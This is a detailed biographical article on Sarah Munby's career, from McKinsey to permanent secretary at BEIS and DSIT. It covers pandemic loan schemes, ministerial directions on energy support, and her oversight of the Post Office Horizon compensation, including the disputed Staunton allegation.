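# Sarah Munby's career: McKinsey, BEIS and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology

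## From McKinsey to the top of the civil service

Sarah Munby is a former British civil servant and management consultant who headed two government departments between July 2020 and July 2025. She was permanent secretary, the most senior official in a department, first at the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) and then at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), whose remit included artificial intelligence. Permanent secretaries are not politicians and stay in post when ministers change. In her farewell message, reported in Dunton's *DSIT perm sec to quit civil service* (2025), Munby said she had led the two departments under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state, the cabinet ministers in political charge of a department.

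Her posts, in order:

- Until about 2004: assistant economist, Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra)
- About 2004 to 2019: McKinsey & Company, latterly as a partner
- July 2019 to 19 July 2020: director general for business sectors, BEIS
- 20 July 2020 to 6 February 2023: permanent secretary, BEIS
- February 2023 to July 2025: permanent secretary, DSIT

*Sarah Munby*, a profile by the Centre for Science and Policy at Cambridge University, where she held a fellowship, gives July 2025 as the end date. Some accounts put her departure in 2024, but she was still in post in March 2025, when she told her staff that she would leave that summer. The 2004 date in the list is calculated from the 15 years Munby has said she spent at McKinsey, because she has not said when she started.

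According to biographical accounts, she has a degree in philosophy, politics and economics from Oxford and a master's in economics from the London School of Economics, though her government biography mentions neither. She then took the job at Defra, which she described as "a brief stint as a junior civil servant after leaving university" in the *First Witness Statement of Sarah Munby* (2024), given to the public inquiry into the Post Office's Horizon computer system. The government biography, *Sarah Munby*, omits this job and dates her arrival in government to 2019, when she was in fact returning.

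### Fifteen years in consultancy

McKinsey is an American management consultancy that advises companies and governments. It organises its consultants partly into practices, which are permanent groups of specialists who work for clients in many industries. When Munby left, she was the partner in charge of the strategy and corporate finance practice in the UK and Ireland.

Strategy consultants help a company's leaders decide which markets to compete in, where to put money and staff, and what to give up. Corporate finance covers the financial side of these decisions, including what a business is worth, whether to buy or sell one, and how to pay for it. McKinsey's *Strategy & Corporate Finance* and *Our People* profile partners who do this work, including one in Chicago who helps companies allocate resources and pursue new lines of growth, and one in Austin who advises semiconductor companies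 on growth strategy, mergers and acquisitions.

Munby's profiles describe her clients only as "some of the UK's largest companies", whose strategic direction she helped to change, so an outsider can't judge how good her advice was or what came of it. Her specialism carried over into the public sector. The University of Manchester's *Sarah Munby* lists a past seat on the board of UK Government Investments, the state's centre of expertise in corporate governance and corporate finance.

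Her other strand of work at McKinsey was productivity, the value a business or country produces per hour of work. According to the Centre for Science and Policy, she led much of the firm's work on productivity across the UK economy. It is harder to establish what she wrote herself. McKinsey set out its case at the time in *Productivity*, a discussion paper on the British economy after the Brexit referendum, but the web version has no byline. Bloomberg's *Brexit Could Be a Chance to Boost Britain's Dire Productivity* (2016) names Vivian Hunt and Daniel Mikkelsen as authors and does not mention Munby. The paper is evidence only of her employer's views on the subject.

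The paper begins with Britain's low productivity. A German worker produced 36 percent more per hour than a British one, and only one G7 country was less productive than Britain. McKinsey attributed much of this to a long tail of weak companies. Two-thirds of British employees worked for firms with below-average productivity, after adjusting for industry and size. McKinsey and its academic partners had scored management practices at 14,000 organisations in more than 30 countries and found that better-managed companies were also more productive. They found little or no correlation between those scores and what executives thought of their own management.

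The paper calculates that British companies outside the top quarter would have produced an extra £130 billion in 2013, about 7 percent of GDP, if each had matched a company ranked 10 percent above it. This figure measures the size of the gap and is not a forecast, because it assumes that weak firms can copy stronger ones. Better management was one of the paper's six priorities, along with more women in work, a more productive public sector, better schools, a closer match between skills and jobs, and more affordable housing.

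McKinsey's remarks on the public sector are relevant to Munby's next move. According to official figures, government productivity had been flat since 1997, and the firm estimated that a 10 percent improvement could yield £50 billion a year. It recommended that departments set priorities on firmer evidence, manage capital projects more tightly and develop "private sector–style procurement and supply-chain expertise".

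McKinsey also worked on a business-led campaign that made a similar argument to company bosses. Be the Business's *How good is your business really?* sets out the findings of the Productivity Leadership Group, led by Sir Charlie Mayfield, then chairman of the John Lewis Partnership. The group found that few businesses measured their productivity and that most, when asked, said they were above average. McKinsey supported the project's work on measurement, which built an online tool for companies to compare themselves with others. Munby's role in the project, if any, is not on record.

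### Entering government

Munby joined BEIS in July 2019 as director general for business sectors. Directors general rank just below permanent secretary and usually run one group within a department. She told Civil Service World, a trade magazine for officials, that she was drawn by the chance to make a difference to the large and varied problems that government handles (Brecknell, 2023). Her first year included preparations for leaving the European Union and then the start of the Covid pandemic.

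The top job came open in the spring of 2020, when Alex Chisholm, the permanent secretary, left to become permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office and chief operating officer of the civil service. Sam Beckett ran the department as acting head for three months while the government looked for a successor. The government announced in *New Permanent Secretary announced at Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy* that Munby had got the post after a "cross-Whitehall competition", which normally means one among people already working in government. If so, her year as a director general mattered a great deal, because it made her eligible. The Cabinet Secretary, Sir Mark Sedwill, appointed her with the approval of the prime minister, Boris Johnson, and the secretary of state, Alok Sharma.

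Sedwill credited her with helping businesses prepare for Brexit and respond to Covid, and cited the "wealth of experience" she brought from McKinsey. His praise shows that the head of the civil service was happy to present a consultancy career as a qualification, but every senior appointment comes with such praise, and it doesn't show how the selectors weighed the candidates. Munby later called the timing "a bit crazy". She has told a conference that a new job should be like a child's shoes, half a size too big, to leave room to grow.

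People disagree about how well the civil service fills these posts. In *Who runs Whitehall* (2024), a study by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, interviewees with private-sector experience argued that a less scripted and deeper selection process would lead to better decisions. The think tank agreed, and judged the existing process rigid and "easily gamed". It also found that median pay had fallen since 2014, after inflation, by about £35,000 for directors general and £40,000 for permanent secretaries, which makes it harder to recruit anyone with a well-paid alternative. These findings are not about Munby's own appointment, but the fall in pay would be expected to deter a McKinsey partner.

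### What she has said about the two sectors

Her government biography describes her as "a passionate advocate" of the private and public sectors learning from each other. In her own remarks, Munby is more specific and tends to defend the civil service against the people she used to work among. She told Brecknell that her biggest surprise on arrival was how wrong the usual labels were. Outsiders call the civil service slow, but she often found it working at "warp speed". She also rejected the idea that officials do not innovate, citing the pandemic's loans, grants and vaccine programme.

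Munby was speaking as a serving permanent secretary to a magazine that officials read, so her compliments need some discounting. Her concessions are more useful. She said government is more hierarchical than business, partly because decisions go up to secretaries of state. She thought this "completely correct", since ministers have the mandate to decide, but said it produces a more centralised culture "than you can get away with in a private sector organisation". That culture hinders new ideas. Munby said people agree with a leader more often as the leader becomes more senior, mostly because of the hierarchy rather than any gain in wisdom. Her remedy was for leaders to admit mistakes and thank the people who challenge them.

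In an interview that the Civil Service (2024) published on its blog, Munby said that most successful entrepreneurs have at least one failed company behind them, and that officials should likewise examine what went wrong without looking for someone to blame. But she thought it was wrong to take risks with the many government services the public depends on, and wanted experiments to happen in contained settings. She thought the civil service already had good ideas and needed to get better at spreading the ones that worked.

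Munby said that she had found colleagues welcoming and settled in fast, but that the data "clearly" showed other outsiders having a worse time. She expected this to improve with Places for Growth, the programme for moving civil service jobs out of London, and with a wider range of specialist senior posts, since outsiders want to know that their particular skills will make a difference. She has said less in public about what companies might learn from government, although she praised officials' expertise and ability to handle complexity.

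### What a permanent secretary does

The job has three parts, the first of which is advice. Ministers decide policy, and officials supply the evidence and the options, including the unwelcome ones. A permanent secretary is the secretary of state's most senior official adviser and is also responsible for the quality of the advice that everyone else in the department sends to ministers. Munby told Brecknell that part of the difficulty was helping staff to speak up "in a way that ministers find hearable".

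She also ran the organisation, which at BEIS had some 6,000 civil servants. Most business reached her only after passing through several layers. Post Office matters, for instance, went from a team of officials to their director, then to a director general, and then to Munby. In 2022 she sat on the panel that advised on the choice of a new Post Office chair, but the secretary of state, Kwasi Kwarteng, made the decision. In *Leadership*, a post for the civil service's blog, Munby (2021) argued that setting a goal, handing out a plan and checking that staff carry it out might work in stable times, but that when events were as unpredictable as they had been, leaders had to trust their teams to work out the detail.

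The last part of the role is responsibility for money, where a permanent secretary differs most from a chief executive. As the department's principal accounting officer, Munby was, in her words to the inquiry, "personally responsible for the effective stewardship of Departmental resources". A chief executive answers to a company's board, while an accounting officer answers to Parliament, in practice to the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that questions officials about value for money. An accounting officer cannot pass this responsibility to the minister simply by pointing out that the minister wanted the spending.

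The Treasury's rulebook, *Managing Public Money*, has four tests for the accounting officer to apply to a spending proposal:

- Regularity: the department has the legal power to spend the money, and the spending fits what Parliament and the Treasury have authorised.
- Propriety: the proposal meets the standards of conduct that Parliament expects of public bodies, for example in handling conflicts of interest.
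- Value for money: it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing, for the public purse as a whole and not just for the department.
- Feasibility: the department can carry it out accurately, sustainably and on the intended timetable.

Suppose a secretary of state wants a new grant scheme open to businesses within a fortnight. The legal power exists and nobody stands to gain improperly, but the department has no time to check applicants, and its analysts expect heavy losses to fraud. The scheme meets the standards of regularity and propriety but probably fails on value for money. The accounting officer first tries to fix it, perhaps with smaller grants, a later start or a basic identity check.

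If the minister will not accept the changes, the accounting officer explains in writing which test the proposal fails and why, and asks for a ministerial direction, a written order to go ahead anyway. The minister can still drop or amend the plan. Once the minister signs the direction, the accounting officer has to carry it out, and responsibility for the decision passes to the minister. The accounting officer sends the papers to the Treasury and to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads Parliament's spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, and normally alerts the Public Accounts Committee. The department then publishes the exchange, unless there is a reason to keep it confidential for a time.

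A direction does not change the law, so spending that lacked a legal basis still lacks one after the minister signs. An accounting officer who cannot show that a scheme is value for money has to ask for a direction, even if she would have made the same choice as the minister. This can happen in an emergency, when the money may have to go out before the evidence exists.

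## Running the business and energy department, 2020 to 2023

BEIS had one of the widest remits in Whitehall. The *Second Witness Statement of Sarah Munby* (2024), written for the Post Office inquiry, gives its budget as about £30 billion a year. The department had about 6,000 core staff, who worked in nine groups. It was also responsible for more than 40 arm's-length bodies, public organisations that it owned or funded but did not run day to day. They included UK Research and Innovation, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the Met Office and Companies House.

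Munby worked for four secretaries of state at BEIS in under three years. Alok Sharma left in January 2021 and Kwasi Kwarteng in September 2022. Jacob Rees-Mogg then served for seven weeks, and Grant Shapps held the post until the department closed. BEIS also had to set up a second headquarters in Manchester and Salford, as part of the effort to move civil service jobs out of London.

The department's varied work made it hard to oversee. In October 2019, when Munby was still a director general, internal auditors found that officials dealing with the Post Office could not see how the company managed its risks. Munby told the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024) that the weakness was general and that the department's system for escalating risks needed "more maturity". Staff were meant to pass serious risks up from their directorate's register to their group's and then to the department's. During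 her tenure, BEIS created an implementation directorate to improve this system. She thought the resulting system "reasonably effective" but could not recall in detail how Post Office risks moved through it.

### Pandemic support

The main Covid schemes were already running when Munby took over. Her predecessors, Alex Chisholm and Sam Beckett, had sought and received ministerial directions from Sharma on six grant and loan schemes, according to Civil Service World's *Business secretary overrules value-for-money concerns with ministerial directions for coronavirus schemes*. Ministers issued more directions in 2020 than in any earlier year. Durrant, of the Institute for Government, thought this understandable in a crisis but warned against making a habit of it.

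Between March 2020 and March 2022, BEIS sent £22.6 billion to businesses through local councils. Dunton (2023) reported in *Recovering £1.1bn in Covid debts will be ‘incredibly hard’* that about £1.1 billion of this was paid out wrongly. Gareth Davies, a later permanent secretary, told MPs that BEIS had been "loosey-goosey" at the start. Munby was not yet in charge during those first months, but she was for most of the next two years.

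She had to account to Parliament more often for the Bounce Back Loan Scheme, which a quarter of British businesses used. Banks made the loans, and the state promised to cover the whole loss if a borrower did not repay. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Bounce Back Loans Scheme; and BEIS Annual Report and Accounts* (2022), Anne Boden, the founder of Starling Bank, explained the scheme's main weakness. An earlier scheme had been too slow, so the new one required fraud checks but forbade credit checks, and lenders could not tell who would be able to repay.

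Munby first gave evidence on the Bounce Back Loan Scheme in November 2020 (Public Accounts Committee, *Covid-19*, 2020). In January 2022 she argued that it had met its first aim of getting money quickly to firms of every kind and region (Public Accounts Committee, *Bounce Back Loan Scheme*, 2022). Business failures had been below their usual rate for much of the pandemic. She would not yet call the scheme value for money, because some borrowers had ten years to repay and an evaluation would take several years.

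The department's central estimate at the time was that 37 percent of the lending would be lost, within a range of 31 to 48 percent. A year earlier the range had been 35 to 60 percent. James Wild, a Conservative member of the committee, put the possible loss at £17 billion, about £12 billion of it from firms that could not pay and the rest from fraud. He also suggested that the total might be far too high, since the economy was doing better than expected.

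Ministers had chosen the full guarantee, but the department was partly responsible for later decisions about recovering money. Munby said that BEIS had considered pursuing unpaid debts itself after the banks had finished, but decided against it. She argued that the banks were already the experts, and that anything beyond their normal methods would either cost more than it brought in or punish small firms.

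That left much dependent on the banks, which had little of their own money at stake. Munby answered that the state could refuse to honour a guarantee if auditors found that a lender had not tried hard enough. In a report covered by the Jersey Evening Post, the committee accused BEIS of a "laissez-faire approach" to the organisations that delivered its programmes and of "slow progress" against loan fraud. Lord Agnew, a minister, resigned in January 2022 over what he called officials' "woeful" handling of fraud and error in pandemic support. He later aimed a gibe about a "Dad's Army operation" at the Treasury, whose permanent secretary rejected the charge of complacency, as Markson (2022) reported in *‘We did what we could as quickly as we could’*.

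At least one of the department's own safeguards had also failed. BEIS automatically objected when a company that still owed a Covid loan applied to be struck off the register, because a dissolved company cannot be pursued for its debts. In *Covid loans* (2022), a letter sent six days before the January hearing, Munby told the committee's chair that an incident in November 2021 had disrupted the renewal of these objections. She had already informed the National Audit Office.

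By December 2022, HSBC had told the committee that about 17 percent of its loans were in arrears or default, and NatWest that 88 percent of its loans were on schedule or repaid. Both large banks' figures compare well with the 37 percent estimate, but the scheme had about eight years left to run. Starling, which had more young companies among its borrowers, had one of the highest default rates.

### Net zero and energy bills

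The Net Zero Strategy of October 2021 set out how Britain would reduce its net greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. Ministers chose the target and the policies, and officials supplied the analysis. In July 2022 the High Court ruled the strategy unlawful because officials had not given the minister who approved it enough information. They had not told him how much each policy would contribute, or how the government would make up the last 5 percent or so of the cuts required for 2033 to 2037. The department's advice to ministers was part of Munby's responsibility, but the case was not about her own conduct.

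Energy bills were by then the more urgent problem. Prices had been rising before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and they rose much further afterwards. That September the new prime minister, Liz Truss, announced the Energy Price Guarantee, which limited what a typical household would pay for gas and electricity. She also announced a parallel scheme for businesses, schools and hospitals. Munby asked Rees-Mogg for a ministerial direction for each scheme.

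In her letter of 29 September 2022 on the household scheme, *Energy Price Guarantee (Domestic)*, Munby called the scheme "necessary and urgent" and assessed it against the accounting officer's tests. It would have to start before Parliament had granted full enforcement powers. Even a low rate of fraud would be expensive at this scale, and she could not yet give full assurance about the associated schemes, particularly in Northern Ireland, where the market is regulated differently. The scheme would overpay energy suppliers in the early months, a flaw officials would have removed given more time. Above all, nobody had had time to compare it fully with the alternatives, so she could not vouch for its value for money.

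Rees-Mogg's reply, published by BEIS (2022), accepted that she could not give full assurance and directed her to proceed. Munby had asked him to keep the letters confidential while the department finished its contracts with suppliers, because she did not want to damage confidence in the launch. They came out 26 days later, as Markson (2022) noted in *Energy relief schemes put ‘very large’ amount of public money at risk*. By then Truss had cut the guarantee from two years to six months and announced her resignation. Parliament's watchdogs had already received copies of the letters in the usual way.

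In *Energy Bill Relief Scheme* (2022), her letter of 24 October about the scheme for businesses, Munby gave the further reason that the support was universal and untargeted, and so would "contain significant deadweight", meaning that some of the money would go to organisations that could have managed without it. Rees-Mogg signed that direction the same day, in a letter that BEIS (2022) also published, and had left office by the time Markson's article appeared on 26 October.

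Munby supported intervention in both letters. Ministers decided who would get help, how much and for how long, and she decided only that she could not certify the spending on the evidence she had.

### Overseeing the Post Office

Munby spent more time on the Post Office than on any other public body. The company is state-owned, and most of its branches belong to self-employed subpostmasters. From 1999 its Horizon computer system, supplied by Fujitsu, showed false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Post Office treated them as theft or false accounting, and courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Others lost their savings or businesses repaying the supposed losses.

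The Post Office prosecutions had ended before Munby joined the government. She was responsible for how the company behaved afterwards, including how it compensated its victims. The Post Office had its own board, and BEIS oversaw the company in two ways. UK Government Investments looked after the state's interests as shareholder and had a representative on the board, while a policy team in the department dealt with ministers, Parliament and the Treasury.

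#### The censure of Tim Parker

Parker chaired the Post Office from October 2015 to September 2022. Soon after his appointment, he commissioned a review of the company's handling of Horizon complaints at the request of the minister, Baroness Neville-Rolfe. Two barristers, Jonathan Swift and Christopher Knight, carried it out (*The Swift Review*, 2022). The company's chief lawyer told Parker to restrict circulation of their report to protect its legal confidentiality, and he did not show it to the rest of the board. BEIS learned of this in 2020, after the Post Office sent it a copy in preparation for a parliamentary hearing.

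Munby and her colleagues considered advising ministers to dismiss the chair. After consulting the rest of the board, Ken McCall, the senior independent director, told them that dismissal would be "unfair/disproportionate". Officials also worried about losing a chair at a critical moment. They recommended a formal censure, and Paul Scully, the minister for postal affairs, approved it.

The *Letter from Mrs Sarah Munby to Mr Tim Parker* (2020), dated 7 October, is mild for a reprimand. In it, Munby calls Parker's decision a mistake, says that "we are disappointed" and ends by thanking him for his work on the company's new direction. She does not use the word "censure". When the inquiry's counsel suggested that the criticism was too weak, Munby replied that the letter was among the harshest she had ever written to the chair of an arm's-length body. That may be true, but it would also show how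 gently Whitehall reprimands people.

Parker stayed for almost two more years. Munby has since said that not dismissing him was "perhaps the wrong decision", because she now sees the failure to share the review as a critical moment in the scandal. She accepted responsibility along with ministers, but said that McCall and the board had given the government the wrong advice, out of "group-think and conservatism".

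#### Withholding the money

The department's next serious dispute with the Post Office was about the company's legal costs. BEIS had been pressing it to forecast and control them, and the company insisted that it had done all it could. In September 2021, after officials checked that it would not cause an immediate operational problem, Munby and Scully agreed to withhold two payments, £64 million for investment in the branch network and £12.5 million in subsidy. Withholding the money carried a theoretical risk that BEIS was exceeding its legal powers.

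The Post Office brought in cost controls, and BEIS released the money in February 2022. But in December of that year Munby was writing to the new chair, Henry Staunton, to ask for "effective management of legal costs" again. (He later made an allegation about a meeting with her, which she denies.)

On paper, the government had plenty of power over the company. Munby listed these means of influence:

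- refusing consent to the appointment or removal of directors and the chief executive
- arguing its case through its representative on the board
- providing or withholding public funding
- vetoing any single item of spending over £50 million
- approving the company's strategic plan
- since early 2020, ordering the company to take a particular action

Munby told the inquiry that an order works when the secretary of state can require the company to choose one of two options. But if the company is ordered to reduce its legal costs, it can reply that it needs the lawyers, or that a contract has a year left to run, and the order becomes a negotiation. Removing the chair destabilises the organisation, and withholding money may push it into financial trouble. In her view, this left few levers with "teeth" for important operational matters, and a good working relationship mattered more than another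 formal power.

The argument is persuasive about legal costs but weaker on compensation. The inquiry's counsel asked Munby whether she had ever considered withholding money to make the Post Office deal with claimants faster. She had not, and said that nobody had proposed it. She explained that the company had openly resisted on legal costs, whereas on compensation it kept agreeing to do more and was gradually improving. By that reasoning, an organisation that agrees and then moves slowly could avoid the strongest penalty indefinitely. In October 2022, however, the Post Office's chief executive, Nick Read, told BEIS that the department's involvement in running compensation was overbearing.

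#### Slow compensation

In July 2020 officials expected the scheme for postmasters who had suffered shortfalls to receive about 500 claims and cost £35 million. It eventually received around 2,500 applications, at an estimated cost of £150 million. Munby apologised for its slow start and said the government had not pressed the Post Office hard enough to set up a robust operation.

A separate scheme covered people whose convictions the courts had overturned. In June 2021 officials gave Kwarteng the arguments for and against running it within BEIS, without recommending either course. Kwarteng, whose decision it was, left it with the Post Office. Munby had thought the choice finely balanced and had not pushed for firmer advice. She now thinks the government should probably have taken over the schemes sooner, more because many postmasters could not trust the company that had wronged them than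 because the government would have run the schemes better.

Claimants who had sued the Post Office and settled waited for a different reason, which was that officials could find no parliamentary authority to pay them more. Legal bills had taken most of their settlement. Officials kept searching for that authority, although ministers might have passed a new law instead, and announced further funding only in March 2022. Munby compared this to boiling a frog, because each extra week of searching seemed reasonable even though the total delay did not.

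She has also asked whether the government should have made large flat payments from the start, without assessing each claim. It later offered fixed sums of £75,000 to people with shortfalls and £600,000 to those with overturned convictions. During Covid and the energy crisis, ministers had used directions to pay out very large sums that the normal tests would not have allowed. Munby said that nobody proposed this to her for the Post Office, and that it would have met resistance from the Treasury, ministers and possibly "me as an Accounting Officer". She had no occasion to request a direction because no minister asked to spend the money this way, and officials did not offer ministers the option, although they could have.

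Munby said she never met anyone who opposed full and fair compensation. The inquiry's first report, published in 2025, criticised the Post Office and the government for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" over redress. Both accounts may be accurate, since she accepted that good intentions at the top did not always carry through to the examination of individual claims.

Her most personal regret was about the people making those claims. Her briefings had been typical civil service documents, "focused on the facts and next steps", and had not conveyed the continuing human tragedies. She wrote that she "should have personally pushed to meet with postmasters", and wondered whether officials and ministers would have acted more boldly if they had better understood what the postmasters had suffered.

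### The break-up of BEIS

In February 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, dissolved BEIS and split its work among three new departments, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, the Department for Business and Trade, and DSIT. The business department took on the Post Office and the attempt to recover Covid money. The energy department took over the schemes to help with energy bills, and by March its permanent secretary was writing to the Public Accounts Committee about the next scheme for businesses, in a letter included in BEIS's *Energy Price Guarantee* (2022). Munby became permanent secretary of DSIT.

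## The Post Office allegation and the Donelan libel payment

In February 2024, a year after Munby moved to DSIT, a former chair of the Post Office accused her of telling him in a private meeting to hold up compensation for victims of the Horizon scandal. A few weeks later she had to defend DSIT's decision to settle a libel complaint against its secretary of state, for which she had approved the spending.

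### Staunton's allegation

Henry Staunton became chair of the Post Office on 1 December 2022, and Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, dismissed him on 28 January 2024. Three weeks later the Sunday Times published an interview in which he said that "a fairly senior person" had told him early on to stall spending on compensation and on replacing Horizon, and to "limp into the election". He said he had refused to take part. On 21 February The Times named Munby as that person.

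Their jobs had overlapped for only two months, and they had met once, on 5 January 2023. By the time he was dismissed, another department was responsible for the Post Office, and she had no role in the decision. Munby told the Post Office inquiry that the allegation was "completely false" and that no minister or colleague had ever asked her to stall payments.

On the day The Times named her, she took the unusual step of writing to Badenoch, a minister in a different department, to rebut the claim. The government published her letter with two notes of the meeting. A spokesperson said in the UK government's *Response to claims on the governance of Post Office Limited* (2024) that neither note suggested any wish to slow compensation.

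### Two notes of one meeting

Staunton emailed his note to Nick Read, the Post Office's chief executive, the morning after the meeting. Munby's private secretary, the only other person present, sent the department's note to colleagues that afternoon. Munby did not see Staunton's version at the time, so the two notes are independent records.

*Henry Staunton's Note of Meeting with Sarah Munby* (Staunton, 2023) is mostly about money. It describes a deficit of £210 million, which the company had reduced by £170 million before another £120 million of costs left a shortfall of £160 million. Half of the new costs came from Horizon, and the rest from the inquiry and from telephone and internet services. Staunton also warned of branch closures, because half of all post offices had lost money or made less than £5,000 in the previous year.

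Staunton recorded that Munby was sympathetic but told him there was no appetite before the election to "rip off the band aid". According to his note, she said it was not the time for long-term issues and the Post Office needed a plan to "hobble" up to the election, while the company and BEIS should do the long-term thinking for a new government "of whichever colour". "Hobble" is close enough to "limp" to show that Staunton was remembering a real conversation when he spoke to the Sunday Times, but his note does not mention compensation.

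The department's note, *Henry Staunton (HS) intro with Sarah Munby (SM)* (UK government, 2023), gives a similar account. Munby listed three obstacles to giving the company more money: BEIS did not have it, the Treasury would not approve it without a long-term plan, and any payment had to comply with subsidy rules. She thought the government might do "something small" to buy time.

The published copy has several passages blanked out. Counsel read out a fuller version at the inquiry hearing transcribed in the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *1 October 2024* (2024), and the blanked-out passages were largely about Read's pay. Staunton had asked ministers to raise it from a maximum of £788,500 to more than £1.1 million.

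One line in the department's note does bear on compensation. Staunton raised the "targets" mentioned at an inquiry hearing. Munby explained that BEIS had wrongly told the inquiry that the Post Office was supposed to make offers on all claims in its shortfall scheme by the end of 2022, and that BEIS had expressed disappointment that the Post Office reached only 95 percent. Staunton was therefore objecting that the department had made the Post Office look slow.

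#### What Staunton said it meant

Staunton gave evidence to MPs under oath on 27 February 2024, after finding his note. According to the transcript, the Business and Trade Committee's *Post Office and Horizon Compensation* (2024), he no longer described a direct instruction. He said that when Munby told him money was tight, he answered that the Post Office had only three big outflows it could reduce: the inquiry, compensation and the replacement for Horizon. He also told her that the company had to do right by postmasters. She repeated that money was tight, and he left in no doubt that he would have to look at all three. He agreed that "a nod and a wink", a phrase he credited to the committee's chair, summed up the exchange.

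He said he had never meant the note as a full record and had written down the phrases that struck him as odd. He also said he told Read to carry on paying compensation and, if anything, to speed it up.

By Staunton's account, he named compensation aloud and defended it on moral grounds, so it is odd that he left this out of a note that broke down the other costs to the nearest £10 million. The omission would be easier to understand if he had only thought of compensation privately, as a new chair may well do with his largest bills on hearing that money is tight. At the inquiry in October, he said that redress had not been discussed "at length", and that after a month in the job it was too early to tell Munby it was going too slowly. This does not fit easily with the exchange he had described to MPs.

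He was also wrong to suggest to the committee that Munby's side had no record from the time. As he pointed out, she wrote her letter to Badenoch 13 months after the meeting, but her private secretary's note dated from the day after it.

MPs pressed Staunton on why he had not raised the matter with ministers, even after a minister told the Commons in March and July 2023 that the government wanted to pay faster. Staunton replied that he had already decided to ignore the message, so he had nothing to complain about. Munby said he never queried it with her either.

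Staunton's better evidence was a letter Munby had sent to his predecessor setting priorities for 2022–23. In it, she asked for compensation that was "fair for claimants and taxpayers", and for officials and the company to explore delivering redress "at a lower cost". Staunton told the inquiry that he found this deeply disturbing. The letter does show that the department was thinking about the cost, but Munby also asked in it for swift compensation and for the company to aim to make every shortfall offer by the end of 2022.

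#### Munby's explanation

Munby said the remarks about the election responded to the changes Staunton was describing, which included the possible closure of more than a third of branches and a new legal status for the company. She thought no government would start such changes at the end of a Parliament, when its successor could undo the work. She advised running the company better, seeking some short-term money and preparing for the review that an incoming government would probably want.

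This reading fits both notes, which refer to the size of the branch network and to long-term plans. It also fits the government's later decision, in December 2023, to give the Post Office another £253 million for its operations, including £103 million towards replacing Horizon.

### Ring-fenced compensation

Munby's other argument was that the Post Office could not have eased its finances by delaying compensation, because the money was ring-fenced. This means that the Treasury had set it aside for one purpose and the company could not spend it on anything else. She described the arrangement in her first statement to the inquiry:

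1. The Post Office had an operational budget, which came mostly from its own trading income. The government added £50 million a year in subsidy and £177 million of one-off investment. The company paid for the inquiry, the Horizon replacement and its telephone and internet services from this budget.
2. The government funded compensation separately, and by January 2023 had committed more than £1 billion to it.
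3. The Treasury kept the compensation money until the Post Office paid a claim, and only then released it.
4. To use the money for something else, the company would have needed the explicit agreement of both the business secretary and Treasury ministers.

If the Post Office had owed a postmaster £50,000 and delayed paying for a year, the money would have stayed with the Treasury and the company's £160 million shortfall would not have changed.

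Staunton told the Business and Trade Committee that the money was only "mainly" ring-fenced and that, according to the Post Office's accounts, the government's support was not a financial guarantee. He argued that if the compensation bill fell, the Treasury could spend the difference on the health service or tax cuts.

He was right that the ring-fence did not remove the Treasury's interest in a smaller bill. But that is a different allegation from the one about the Post Office's finances, and it fits the notes less well, because they show two people discussing how the company might get more public money. Munby added that any saving would have been far too small to matter in a general election, and that someone managing a £30 billion budget would not look for savings by dropping hints at an introductory meeting.

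### The inquiry's evidence and findings

Munby gave oral evidence to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry on 5 November 2024. Much of the questioning in the transcript, *5 November 2024* (2024), is about how officials weighed cost when they designed the compensation schemes. Counsel showed her an email from June 2020, shortly before she became permanent secretary, in which she asked whether convicted postmasters would prefer a cheaper and less risky route than suing, even if it paid them less. Tom Cooper of UK Government Investments replied that he would expect them to accept some discount, because court cases are slow, expensive and uncertain. Munby agreed that settling for less than a trial might award was one of the policies behind the schemes, but denied that it was the main one.

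Counsel also asked about a later assessment of a compensation scheme, which she had sent back because officials had rated the scheme's value for money as red. She said she wanted the scheme to go ahead. If the rating had been right, she would have had to seek a ministerial direction, but she thought officials had given that rating only because they had not yet worked out the details.

In her account, the value-for-money test depends on what ministers are trying to achieve. Paying people far more than they lost is poor value if the aim is to compensate each person for their own losses, but if ministers decide on flat payments, the accounting officer judges the scheme against that aim. She thought the later, more generous offers became possible because ministers had become much more determined to put things right, almost whatever the cost.

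In the first volume of his report, published in July, the inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, found that the Post Office, the department and ministers had made their commitments to full, fair and prompt redress "in good faith" (Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, 2025). The department's barrister had relied on Munby's evidence that she never met any resistance to those commitments. The finding counts against the idea that the government had a policy of stalling, but it concerns general aims and is not a ruling on what Munby said to Staunton. The volume also did not settle who was at fault for the scandal, as The Independent reported in *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*.

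#### Why redress was slow

Williams was much more critical of the results. He found that paying promptly became "a particular priority" for ministers and the department only from early or mid-2023, around the time Munby left. So for most of her tenure, they sincerely aimed to pay quickly but did not treat it as especially urgent.

One of his examples counts against the argument about ring-fencing. Postmasters continued to apply to the shortfall scheme after it closed in November 2020, and the authorities took a little over two years to decide whether to consider these late claims. Williams attributed this delay to the department's "inability or unwillingness" to agree funding for them with the Post Office. Nearly all of the delay fell within Munby's time at BEIS. A ring-fence only protects money the government has already committed, and the government had not yet committed money for these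 claims.

He also thought that having three separate schemes caused very substantial delays. He was confident that ministers, officials and the company would have chosen a single scheme if they had considered one properly in 2020 or 2021. Claimants' representatives were calling for one by late 2022, but he concluded that starting again then would have made the delays worse.

The scheme for postmasters who had sued the Post Office opened in March 2023, a year and a day after ministers announced it. The department planned to assess and pay nearly 500 claims by August 2024, because its legal power to pay ran out then. Williams wrote that he had never understood how the department could have thought this possible. Parliament removed the deadline in January 2024.

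Williams came close to Munby's view on fixed payments. He inferred that, before ITV broadcast its drama *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, the Treasury would very likely have refused to fund them in all the schemes. He also quoted a claimants' barrister who suspected "an overly legalistic, slow and potentially obstructive attitude" behind the scenes until January 2024. Williams found this criticism hard to dispute for a significant number of claims. At the end of January 2025, 314 shortfall claims from before the November 2020 deadline were still unresolved.

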